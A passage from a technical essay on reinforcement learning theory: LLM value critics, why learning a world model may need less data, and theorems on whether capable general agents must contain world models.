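On familiar problems, the typical error (the square root of the first row) falls modestly, from about 26 to 23 percentage points. The improvement is much larger on two of the unfamiliar sets, where the squared error falls by about half. Random guessing would find the best of eight segments 12.5% of the time, so the one-pass critic is not far above chance there.

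Better critics also seem to have produced a better policy, but the evidence is weak. In a single run, the language model trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 training steps. Three runs of VC-PPO, which uses a one-pass critic, averaged 50.85%, and three runs of GRPO averaged 49.96%. The run with the reasoning critic beat the best VC-PPO run by less than 0.7 points. The reasoning critic also needed about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as a one-pass critic, and Shan and colleagues did not compare the methods using equal amounts of computation.

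An agent can also estimate a value by playing out several continuations and counting how many succeed, which amounts to planning with the model. VinePPO does this during training, using an estimated 4.3 times as much compute as a one-pass critic.

### Is representation really what limits one-pass critics?

The flat error curve fits the theory, but the theory does not strictly predict it. If TC0 and P differ, they differ in how network size must grow as problems get longer. For problems of a fixed length, a larger network can always represent more functions. The theorem also concerns the hardest instances, while these errors are averages over ordinary mathematics problems, so a critic could be very bad at evaluating long circuits and still improve with size on school competition problems.

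The variation between seeds suggests a training problem. Two critics of the same size can represent the same functions whatever their seeds, so if their errors differ sharply, at least the worse one has not reached the limit of what it can represent.

Noise in the training data could also hide the benefits of size. The true value of a partial solution may be 0.5, but each training example is labeled only as a success or a failure, so the label is off by 0.5. The test labels are much less noisy because they average 16 continuations, which adds at most 0.016 to the squared error, too little to explain an error of 0.0666. Training noise can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of critic, since the reasoning critic also learned from single outcomes. But it may have hurt the one-pass critic more, because that critic had to learn a new output layer from the noisy labels, while the reasoning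 critic kept the one from its pretraining.

Several groups have since improved one-pass critics without having them write out any reasoning. *T1* (2026), which describes a command-line agent, raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times in runs with 27 billion parameters. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the average, rose from −39 to 0.11. The limits of TC0 cannot explain a score of −39, because even the simplest circuit can output a constant, and the right constant would score 0.

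*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only the critic's last layer and its training objective. The critic outputs probabilities for 101 small intervals instead of a single number, and the training algorithm uses the probability-weighted average. This raised the mean score of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.88% to 18.74%. The paper attributes the weakness of ordinary critics to optimisation and calibration, and explicitly does not claim that they cannot represent the values.

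Another improvement uses how the probability of success changes as a solution unfolds. If a token is twice as likely in solutions that succeed as in those that fail, it doubles the odds of success, for example from 1:1 to 2:1. These changes add on a logarithmic scale, so in *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the critic output a change at each token and sum the changes to get the value. The trained policies scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with an ordinary critic, for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters respectively. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add long lists of numbers, so this critic is still in TC0, and the gain came from a function that a one-pass critic could in principle already represent.

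In the same work, Wang and colleagues found that one-pass critics remain poor at telling whether the chance of success rose or fell between two points in a solution. When all the critics were trained on the same fixed policy, ordinary ones were right about 50.7% of the time and the new one 52.7%. A limit on representation could still explain part of the remaining error.

Large critics have been useful elsewhere. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one-pass critics for models with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. They included more long, correct solutions in the critic's training data and stopped the new output layer from dominating the early updates. With these changes, policies trained with critics outscored those trained with a modern version of GRPO at every size, by 4.1 points on average at 35 billion parameters and 2.2 at 397 billion. These scores measure the policies,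 so they don't show how the critics' own errors change with size.

Results with small critics are mixed. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a single 0.6-billion-parameter critic helped train an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less well than a full-size critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics together did better than one full-size critic, at least when the training data came from older versions of the policy. Combining critics averages out their errors, so this result also suggests that unreliable training is a large part of the problem.

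Reasoning alone is not enough to estimate values well, either. *CAPO* (2025) has an off-the-shelf language model critique each step in a solution, and combines several critiques by vote. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats such "LLM-as-Critic" methods as a new category with no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning. But a critique addresses whether a step is correct, while a value also depends on who has to finish the solution. A strong student may recover from an error that a weak one could not. When Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the values, its squared error was 0.129, about twice that of the trained one-pass critic, even though GPT-5 could reason first. Qwen3-8B-Base, which could also reason but was not trained as a critic, had an error of 0.299.

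Part of the reasoning critic's advantage comes from information about the solver. When the prompt omits the solver's size and success rate, the critic's error rises from 0.051 to 0.058, which removes about half of its lead over the one-pass critic. The two kinds of critic also differ in their output layer, their training method and whether they judge single tokens or whole segments. Shan and colleagues did not train a critic that gives its 0-to-10 score immediately but is otherwise identical to the reasoning critic, so it is unclear how much of the remaining lead comes from the written steps.

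An accurate critic matters less when the learner can collect more experience. Across more than 1,200 training runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), one-pass critics generally helped when each update used few solutions. In mathematics, at 256 solutions per update, GRPO matched the critics that relied least on their own predictions. Shan and colleagues used updates of that size, which may be why VC-PPO and GRPO finished so close together in their experiment. With enough samples, a language model can learn a good policy without any network that represents its values.

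A sharper test of the theory would use problems in which the experimenter can control the number of consecutive steps, such as circuits of increasing depth. If representation is the limit, the error of well-trained one-pass critics should rise with circuit depth, and adding layers or written steps should reduce that error much more than adding width or improving the training data.

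## Do these results explain why learning a model takes less data?

Zhu and colleagues, and Feng and Zhong, suggest that representation complexity helps explain why model-based learners often need less experience than model-free ones. A simple function is easier to pick out from a set of candidates, and in the worlds they study the model is the simplest function. This argument works under certain assumptions, but the clearest gaps theorists have proved between the two kinds of learner come from what the learner can find out from each observation and what it can assume in advance.

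### Counting hypotheses

A complicated target calls for a larger class of functions, which leaves more candidates to rule out. Feng and Zhong write the typical guarantee as

data needed ≈ poly(d, H, 1/ε) · log |𝓗|

where |𝓗| is the number of hypotheses in the class, H is the horizon, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and d measures how hard it is to collect informative experience.

Suppose a learner sees random examples and discards every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs survives m examples with probability at most 0.9^m, so the chance that any such hypothesis survives is at most |𝓗| × 0.9^m. The number of examples needed to bring this bound below, say, 1% grows with the logarithm of |𝓗|.

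If the rules of a world need a circuit of 100 gates on 20 inputs, there are about 2¹⁵⁴⁰ candidate circuits, and 10,200 examples are enough. If Q* needs 1,000 gates, there are about 2²¹⁶⁰⁰ candidates, and the same guarantee takes 142,000 examples. By this calculation, learning the rules takes about a fourteenth as much data as learning Q*.

The calculation gives a sufficient amount of data, but the learner may need far less. For a network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, the result is about 21 million examples, although such networks often learn from far fewer. Model-based and model-free agents also tend to use networks of similar size, both much larger than necessary, so the calculated number of examples is often about the same for both.

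The calculation also assumes that the learner sees the right answer for each example. An agent learning the rules does, because it observes the next state and the reward. But an agent learning Q* never observes the values of Q*, so it has to estimate them from later rewards or from its own predictions.

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) raises a more basic objection. Every model determines one optimal Q-function, so a set of candidate models gives at most as many candidate Q-functions. In the example above, the learner could restrict itself to the Q-functions that come from planning in each of the 2¹⁵⁴⁰ small models. These include Q*, and by the same calculation 10,200 examples would be enough to find a good approximation of it.

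However, computing any function on this list requires planning, which a small, shallow circuit may be unable to do. The count is therefore a reason to learn the model only if the learner must store Q* in a form it can evaluate quickly. Most model-free agents do store it that way, but a learner with unlimited computing time would do no worse by searching for Q* instead of the model.

### Measurements on simulated robots

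Both papers tested their ordering in the MuJoCo simulator. They first trained an agent with a model-free algorithm (SAC or TD3), then trained small networks to approximate different parts of the problem on the states the agent visited.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Feng and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ant, hopper, half-cheetah, inverted pendulum, walker | Half-cheetah, humanoid, inverted pendulum, ant |
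| Trained agent | SAC | TD3 |
| Networks fitted | Mainly two hidden layers of 32 units | Two or three layers of 16 or 32 units |
| Error measure | Mean squared error ÷ mean square of the target | Root-mean-square error ÷ standard deviation of the target |
| Largest error | Q-function | Q-function, then policy |
| Smallest errors | Next state and reward | Next state and reward |

Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment five times and found a much larger error for the Q-function than for the next state or the reward in all five tasks. Feng and Zhong also used five random seeds, with datasets of 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 examples. Their errors fell in the same order for every task, network size and dataset size, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain the order. Both papers show the sizes of the errors only in charts and base their conclusions on the order.

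### What the errors measure

The next state is easy to predict partly because it is close to the present one. In the hopper task, each action lasts only 8 milliseconds. Suppose a joint angle has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, and typically changes by 0.02 radians in one step. A network that copies the present angle has an error of 4% by Feng and Zhong's measure and 0.16% by that of Zhu and colleagues. If the networks had to predict the change in the angle instead, predicting no change would give an error of about 100%.

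The rewards are also unusually simple. In most of these tasks, the reward is roughly the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, and the state already includes the speed. The pendulum task gives a reward of 1 at every step, so a constant predicts it perfectly. The reward's standard deviation is therefore zero, which leaves Feng and Zhong's ratio undefined.

The Q-function poses a different problem because nobody knows Q* for these robots. Zhu and colleagues instead used the output of SAC's critic as the target. The critic estimates the values of the agent's own policy, and its mistakes become part of the target. A small network may struggle to reproduce those mistakes even if Q* is smooth. Because SAC's critic tends to underestimate values, they repeated the test with a critic from a simpler algorithm and with averages of three simulated runs. The Q-function was still the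 hardest to fit, but an average of three runs also contains noise that no network can predict.

The policy that Feng and Zhong fitted was the output of TD3's policy network, so a network with three layers of 256 units can represent it exactly. The optimal policy could be far more jagged. TD3's critic has the same number of layers and units, so in that sense the policy and the Q-function were about equally complex. The experiment measured how well a much smaller network could approximate each one.

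The two error measures can give very different results. Suppose the Q-values average 300 with a standard deviation of 30, and a network always answers 300. Its error is 100% by Feng and Zhong's measure but only about 1% by Zhu and colleagues' measure, because the large average inflates its denominator. Their measure therefore makes the Q-function look easier to fit, so their finding that it was still the hardest is more convincing.

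The results are also limited because all the states came from the trained agent's own runs. A running robot repeats its stride, and a network can learn to predict the stride without learning what happens after a stumble. But a planner needs to know the effects of actions the agent did not take, and a Q-function is useful only if it ranks those actions correctly.

The two papers agree, so a trained agent's Q-values are probably harder for small networks to fit than its next state. It is less clear that the model would still be the easiest to fit if the networks had to predict changes in the state, or states far from the agent's usual path. Neither experiment measured how much less data an agent would need if it learned a model.

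### A lock that shows which digits are wrong

The lock with the 20-bit code takes about half a million attempts to open by trial and error. Suppose that after each attempt, a light comes on beside every wrong digit. Someone who understands the lights needs at most two attempts.

Sun and colleagues built essentially this world as a factored MDP. The state records the agent's choices, and on the last transition every wrong choice turns into a 2. The agent succeeds only if no 2 appears. A learner with the right class of models needs a number of attempts polynomial in the horizon H, while a model-free learner needs on the order of 2^H. With far fewer attempts, there is some code for which the model-free learner has at least a one-in-three chance of learning a policy that falls short of the best one by more than half the maximum reward.

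The result depends on how Sun and colleagues define "model-free". Under their definition, the learner observes only the values that its candidate functions assign to a state, not the state itself. The candidates here are the optimal Q-functions of all the possible locks. They all assign the same value to every final state that contains a 2, so the learner cannot determine which lights are on.

The model-free learner needs more data because it observes less of each outcome. The number of hypotheses cannot explain the gap. With a 20-bit code there are 2²⁰ possible models and at most 2²⁰ optimal Q-functions, so the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is at most 20 bits for both learners. The complexity of Q* cannot explain the gap either. For a fixed code, Q* only has to indicate whether all the choices so far are correct, which a small constant-depth circuit can check.

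An ordinary deep network reads the state directly. It can also represent far more functions than the optimal Q-functions of the possible locks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer function class can reveal the state and avoid their lower bound. The theorem therefore does not apply to the overparameterised networks that most model-free agents use. Such a network might still learn slowly here, because every reward is zero until the agent first opens the lock, and until then training on rewards alone gives the network no information about the lights.

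Having the right class of models isn't always enough to learn from little data. Suppose the lock has no lights and every code opens it half the time, except for one that opens it 60% of the time. There are again 2²⁰ models, or 20 bits of uncertainty. But a lower bound that Sun and colleagues use for such worlds shows that any learner needs at least about 1.46 million attempts to identify the best code reliably.

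The factor d in the formula for the typical guarantee accounts for this difference. Sun and colleagues propose a version of d for model-based learning, called the witness rank, which is roughly the number of different situations a learner has to visit to rule out every wrong model. The witness rank is never larger than the corresponding quantity for the model-free algorithm they compare against, and in factored MDPs it can be exponentially smaller.

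### Simple targets that take exponential data

A learner can need an enormous amount of data even when it already has a good way to represent its target. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent starts with d numerical features for each state and action, and that a weighted sum of them approximates the target, so the agent only has to find the weights.

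If the approximation error is on the order of √(H/d), where H is the horizon and d is the number of features, the agent may still need a number of attempts exponential in H. With 2,000 features and a horizon of 20, √(H/d) is 0.1. This result holds whether the features represent the model or the Q-functions of all policies. If the features represent the optimal policy, the agent can need exponential data even when they represent it perfectly. These results all hold in deterministic worlds where the agent knows every transition in advance and only has to learn the rewards.

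The proof for Q-functions uses a branching tree with a single reward at the end of one path. A space with many dimensions can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so each path can have its own direction as its features. If the weights point in the direction of the rewarded path, the weighted sum is 1 for that path and close to 0 for all the others. The representation is therefore good, but an agent that tries an unrewarded path learns almost nothing about where the reward is.

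Polynomially many examples would be enough if they came from a fixed distribution and the agent's performance were judged on the same distribution. The hypothesis count describes this situation. An agent, however, has to decide where to collect its examples, and Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent not knowing which states to learn about.

Their results also reverse the order in Feng and Zhong's hierarchy, where policies are usually simpler than value functions. In a deterministic world, an agent whose features represent Q* exactly can learn to act optimally from polynomially many attempts. An agent whose features represent the optimal policy exactly may need exponentially many, even though the policy is no harder to represent in this comparison.

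Du and colleagues left open what happens when the features represent Q* exactly but transitions are random. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that the agent may still need exponential data, even if the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin. If the agent can restart from any state it chooses, polynomially many samples are enough under the same assumptions. Q* is equally complex in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the agent's ability to choose where it restarts.

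### What a value function leaves out

Learning a model can also save data when the value function is simple and the learner knows its exact form. Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, study how to estimate the value of a fixed policy. Suppose the owner of a workshop never repairs any of its twenty machines, and each machine wears independently. The workshop's value is then the sum of twenty values, one for each machine.

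An owner who learns the model can use the machines' independence to study each one separately. But their independence doesn't restrict the value function any further. Cheikhi and Russo prove that for any transition probabilities, including those of machines that affect one another in complicated ways, some choice of rewards gives a value function that is a sum of separate parts. So a learner who knows that the value function has this form can't infer that the machines are independent.

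They measured the effect of this lost information on a standard method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD). LSTD fits a value function so that the value of each state is as close as possible to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They applied it to a system of d quantities that change linearly over time, with some noise. The reward and the value function are both weighted sums of these quantities.

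If any quantity can affect any other, LSTD gives exactly the same answer as first estimating the model and then computing the values. If the learner instead knows that the quantities do not affect one another, the model-based method only has to estimate d numbers to describe the dynamics, rather than d². LSTD cannot use this knowledge, because the set of possible value functions is the same as before.

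Cheikhi and Russo derive formulas for the error when data are plentiful. If there are 40 quantities that each retain 90% of their value from step to step, and the discount factor is 0.9, LSTD's squared error is about 38 times that of learning a model. Squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so LSTD needs about 38 times as much data to be equally accurate. The gap can be even larger when the reward depends on squares and products of the quantities. For ten quantities, the dynamics have 100 unknown numbers, but LSTD in effect estimates 10,000.

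These examples support part of the hypothesis-counting argument, because the model-based learner saves data by ruling out possibilities in advance. People often know which parts of a world do not interact, and they can build this into a model but not into a class of value functions. In the linear example, however, the value function has only d weights, fewer than the model, so the saving does not come from a complicated value function. Cheikhi and Russo describe their point as orthogonal to that of Zhu and colleagues. They also note that a value-based method could be just as efficient if its designer tailored the algorithm to the known structure.

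### Small errors over many steps

A planner applies its model many times, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the model's next state has a 1% chance of differing from the real one at every step. Over 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted total reward can be off by almost 50.

The environment itself can also amplify errors. In the shift world of Dong and colleagues, each step doubles the difference between two nearby states, so an error of one in a million grows to about one after twenty steps. A learner that only approximates the rule therefore needs about one more binary digit of accuracy for each further step it predicts, although a learner that finds the exact rule can still plan perfectly.

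This makes it hard to compare the errors in the MuJoCo experiments. A model with a much smaller one-step error than the Q-function may still lead to worse decisions if the agent uses it to look far ahead, which is probably why BOOTS did badly when it looked 16 steps ahead.

### When data are not the obstacle

Some learning problems are computationally hard even if the agent has all the information it needs. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, consider an agent whose features exactly represent the values of every policy in a given set. They prove that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in the set can be NP-hard.

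Their world resembles the 3-SAT MDP, but the agent cannot give up, and it earns the fraction of clauses that it satisfies. For example, the formula

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

gives a reward of 1 for six of the eight assignments and 1/2 for the other two. An agent that knows the formula needs no experience, but it still has to find a good assignment.

Karimi and Tan also prove that a related problem takes nearly exponential time, assuming a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithms of October 2026 refute that assumption too, so the theorem no longer shows that the problem takes nearly exponential time, though it still might. The NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

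The model-based algorithm that Sun and colleagues analyse also needs little data but a great deal of computation. In each round, it chooses the model that predicts the highest reward among those still consistent with the evidence, and Sun and colleagues give no efficient way to find that model. A guarantee about data alone can therefore make model-based learning look more practical than it is.

### Model-based and model-free agents in practice

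In 2025 benchmark results, model-based agents do not have a clear lead on simulated robot tasks, where the model was easiest to fit in both sets of measurements. They should have one if simple rules were the main reason that learning a model takes less data.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes DreamerV3, which trains its policy on simulated experience from a learned model. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

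*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto et al., 2025) introduced MR.Q, an agent that neither plans nor learns from imagined experience. It outscored DreamerV3 on simulated robots, while DreamerV3 did better on Atari games. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2025) presented SimbaV2, a version of SAC that controls the sizes of the network's weights and features. It achieved the best results to date on 57 continuous-control tasks, also without a model.

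MR.Q borrows from model-based learning by training its features to predict the next state and the reward. It then uses those features to estimate Q-values. Each step of experience therefore provides many numbers to learn from, rather than a single reward. MR.Q's success suggests that an agent can get much of the benefit of learning a model without planning with it.

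## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

MR.Q acts well without planning, so a capable agent doesn't need to plan with a model. But it might still contain one, even if its designer didn't intend it to. Several theorems support versions of this idea, with different definitions of a model and different requirements for the agent. An agent with a single task can do without a model, but if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, the transition probabilities of its world can be inferred from its choices, even if it never plans with them.

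### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats the room in cold weather, cools it in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

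Conant and Ashby proved that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. To see why, suppose that in hot weather an optimal regulator sometimes cools and sometimes does nothing, and that this leads to two different temperatures. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, so a simpler regulator can use just one of those responses and remain optimal.

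Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer must make a model, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. But their "model" is only a mapping from states to responses. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though these are more complex than necessary.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to infer it. A regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that always does the same thing would also count. The entropy criterion is also odd, since a room always at 5 °C is as well regulated as one always at 20 °C. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main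 theorem correct but trivial.

### Two repairs

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some information and must choose what to keep before it learns which decision it faces. Suppose the workshop owner listens to a covered machine in the morning, and in the afternoon a mechanic offers to replace it. The owner should accept if the machine is likely enough to be worn to justify the price. If the price is always the same, the owner only has to remember "accept" or "refuse". If the price could be anything, the owner has to remember the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities there is some price at which the right decisions differ.

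Wentworth proves that any regulator deciding optimally while storing as little as possible must store something equivalent to the Bayesian probability of each state of the system, provided that the later decisions are varied enough to distinguish any two beliefs. This is a model in a much more substantial sense, but it describes only the present state of the world, not the rules by which it changes. The result also depends on the requirement to minimise storage, because a regulator with plenty of memory could record the noise and analyse it later.

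*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of optimality. The regulator only has to keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. Suppose a machine breaks if it runs for three days without a repair, and a timer runs it for two days and repairs it on the third. If the timer and the machine start in step, the machine never breaks. An observer can interpret each position of the timer as a belief about how much wear the machine has had, and these beliefs always update correctly as the timer advances.

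Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator allows an interpretation of this kind, at least in deterministic worlds. Even a doorstop allows one, because an observer can interpret its only state as a permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable position. They call this model trivial because it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each new clue. They also stress that the observer chooses both the goal and the interpretation, so the model is not a property of the agent alone. Their account explains how simple robots can manage without any apparent model, but it also means that knowing that an agent has a model tells us little unless we know how trivial the model is.

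### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. They define a model as an approximation of the world's transition probabilities. They assume the world is a finite MDP with at least two actions, no fixed reward, and transition probabilities that never change, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is a deterministic function of the history and the goal.

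A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of these, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability)

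For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof shows how to find the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a good machine wears out with probability 0.3 each day it runs, and an observer wants to find this number from the owner's behaviour. The owner will run a good machine ten times, repairing it between runs when necessary. Before these trials, the owner's first action commits it to one of two goals. If it starts with a repair, it succeeds when the machine wears out at most r times in the ten trials, and if it starts with a run, it succeeds when the machine wears out more than r times.

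| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal owner switches at r = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.3. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have produced the same switch. With 100 trials and a switch at 30, the range narrows to 0.296 to 0.306. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to estimate the whole transition function.

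An imperfect owner's choices reveal the probability less precisely. If δ is 0.5, the owner may choose a goal that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. The owner could then choose either goal at r = 2 and r = 3, so the switch might come at 2, 3 or 4. Each trial has two steps and the first action adds one more, so ten trials amount to a depth of 21. The theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.2 at that depth, and at most 0.065 with 100 trials. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within 0.05, if it maintained that relative success rate on goals up to a depth of about 17,000.

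Rare events are the exception. If an outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, an optimal agent makes the same choices as it would if the outcome were impossible, until its goals involve about 700 trials. With fewer trials, the outcome will probably never occur. An agent can therefore be very competent at shorter goals without knowing about a rare disaster.

### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

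Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
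| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked well when the agents' average performance was good, which suggests that the theorem's worst-case condition is stricter than necessary.

But these agents were model-based. Each one learned transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them, although the procedure had access only to its choices. The remaining errors are about as large as we would expect the errors in the agents' own models to be. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from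 an agent that has one, but it did not test whether agents develop a model when they are trained without one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if an agent's policy is not optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then no failure rate below 1 holds at every goal depth. Small shortfalls can multiply over a long sequence. For example, an agent that completes each stage 90% as often as an optimal agent completes twenty in a row only 12% as often. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model only if the failure rate stays under a fixed bound below 1 as the goals get deeper, so it cannot guarantee one for these agents.

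Lu and colleagues look at one transition at a time. If an agent has a failure rate δ below 1/2 on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices determine that transition's probability with an error on the order of 1/n + δ. An agent that shops online might have an accurate model of logging in and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against a world whose rules are already known.

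### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that picks between the two goals by coin toss always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the world. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier goal whenever the difference in likelihood is large enough, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

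Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at much simpler goals. The goal "at most three times in ten trials" can be met by 176 sequences of outcomes. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between two sequences, such as the machine wearing out on its first day or staying good for s days in a row. With a wear probability of 0.3, an optimal owner prefers three good days (0.343) to immediate wear, but prefers immediate wear to four good days (0.240), so the two choices place the wear probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents that see the full state, the error with such goals is on the order of (log n)/n, which shrinks faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

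The result for random policies also holds when part of the state is hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually return to the right state for each trial. Only the first action requires any knowledge of the probabilities.

Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals by the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes and every state looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

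### One task or many

All these theorems require competence at a range of tasks. By contrast, the value equivalence principle, which Grimm and colleagues stated in 2020, only requires a model to give the right values for the policies and value functions that matter to the agent. Two models are equivalent in this sense if one step of the Bellman calculation gives the same result with either.

Suppose a machine can be good, scratched or worn, and these conditions are worth 2, 1 and 0 to its owner. Running it leaves it good half the time and worn half the time, for an average value of 1. A model that always predicts a scratched machine also gives a value of 1, so it is as useful to this owner as an accurate model, even though its prediction is wrong every time.

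If the owner takes on a second task in which only a scratched machine is worth anything, the true value of running the machine is 0, but the wrong model gives 1. Each task supplies one equation for the three unknown probabilities, and the probabilities must also add up to 1, so two suitably different tasks are enough to determine all three. With m possible next states, it takes m − 1 such tasks. The principle and the theorems are consistent because an agent with one task can get by with a very inaccurate model, and each further task rules out more of the inaccurate models.

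The tasks must also extend far enough into the future. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state without limiting the value of any single transition probability. If an owner who wants a good machine tomorrow chooses to repair it rather than run it, we learn that repairing is at least as likely to leave it good, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The owner only needs to know how the actions compare, not how likely each outcome is.

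An agent that must cope with changes to the world itself needs to know more than the transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the result in terms of an observer who knows the agent's goal and sees how it acts after various local interventions on the world's variables.

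Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, worn machines rattle. If the environment never changes, a machine's owner can use the rattle as a sign of wear without knowing which causes which. But if someone fits rubber mounts that silence the machine, the owner needs to know that the rattle was only a symptom of wear.

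| What the agent must do well | What its behaviour determines |
|---|---|
| One task | Which actions it takes to be good enough for that task |
| Any goal about the next state | How actions compare, but no probabilities |
| Choices between goals with many trials | The probabilities of the transitions involved |
| A known task after many different changes to the world | A causal model |

### Can a model be recoverable but unused?

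The main objection to these theorems is that an observer may be able to recover a model that the agent neither stores nor uses. The owner in the example could have memorised the right choice for each value of r without representing the number 0.3. *Math for AI safety* notes that the causal theorem does not settle whether or how the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

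One reply is that the information must be somewhere in the agent, because the agent's internal activity produces its policy and so determines everything the policy determines. In the example, the memorised choices are almost a record of the probability, since switching at 3 out of 10 amounts to writing "about 0.3". This is a convincing argument that the agent stores the information, if we count any code that an observer could translate. It does not show that the agent uses the information for anything other than making those choices.

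The proof needs only about n goals for each transition, and an agent could memorise the answers to those. A defender could still argue, going beyond the theorem, that memorisation is implausible for a truly general agent. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles unfamiliar goals must therefore have some compact way of working out the answers, and estimating probabilities is an obvious candidate.

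The hidden-state result shows that an agent may make little use of its model. An agent that moves at random after its first choice uses its knowledge to decide which goal to attempt, but not where to go.

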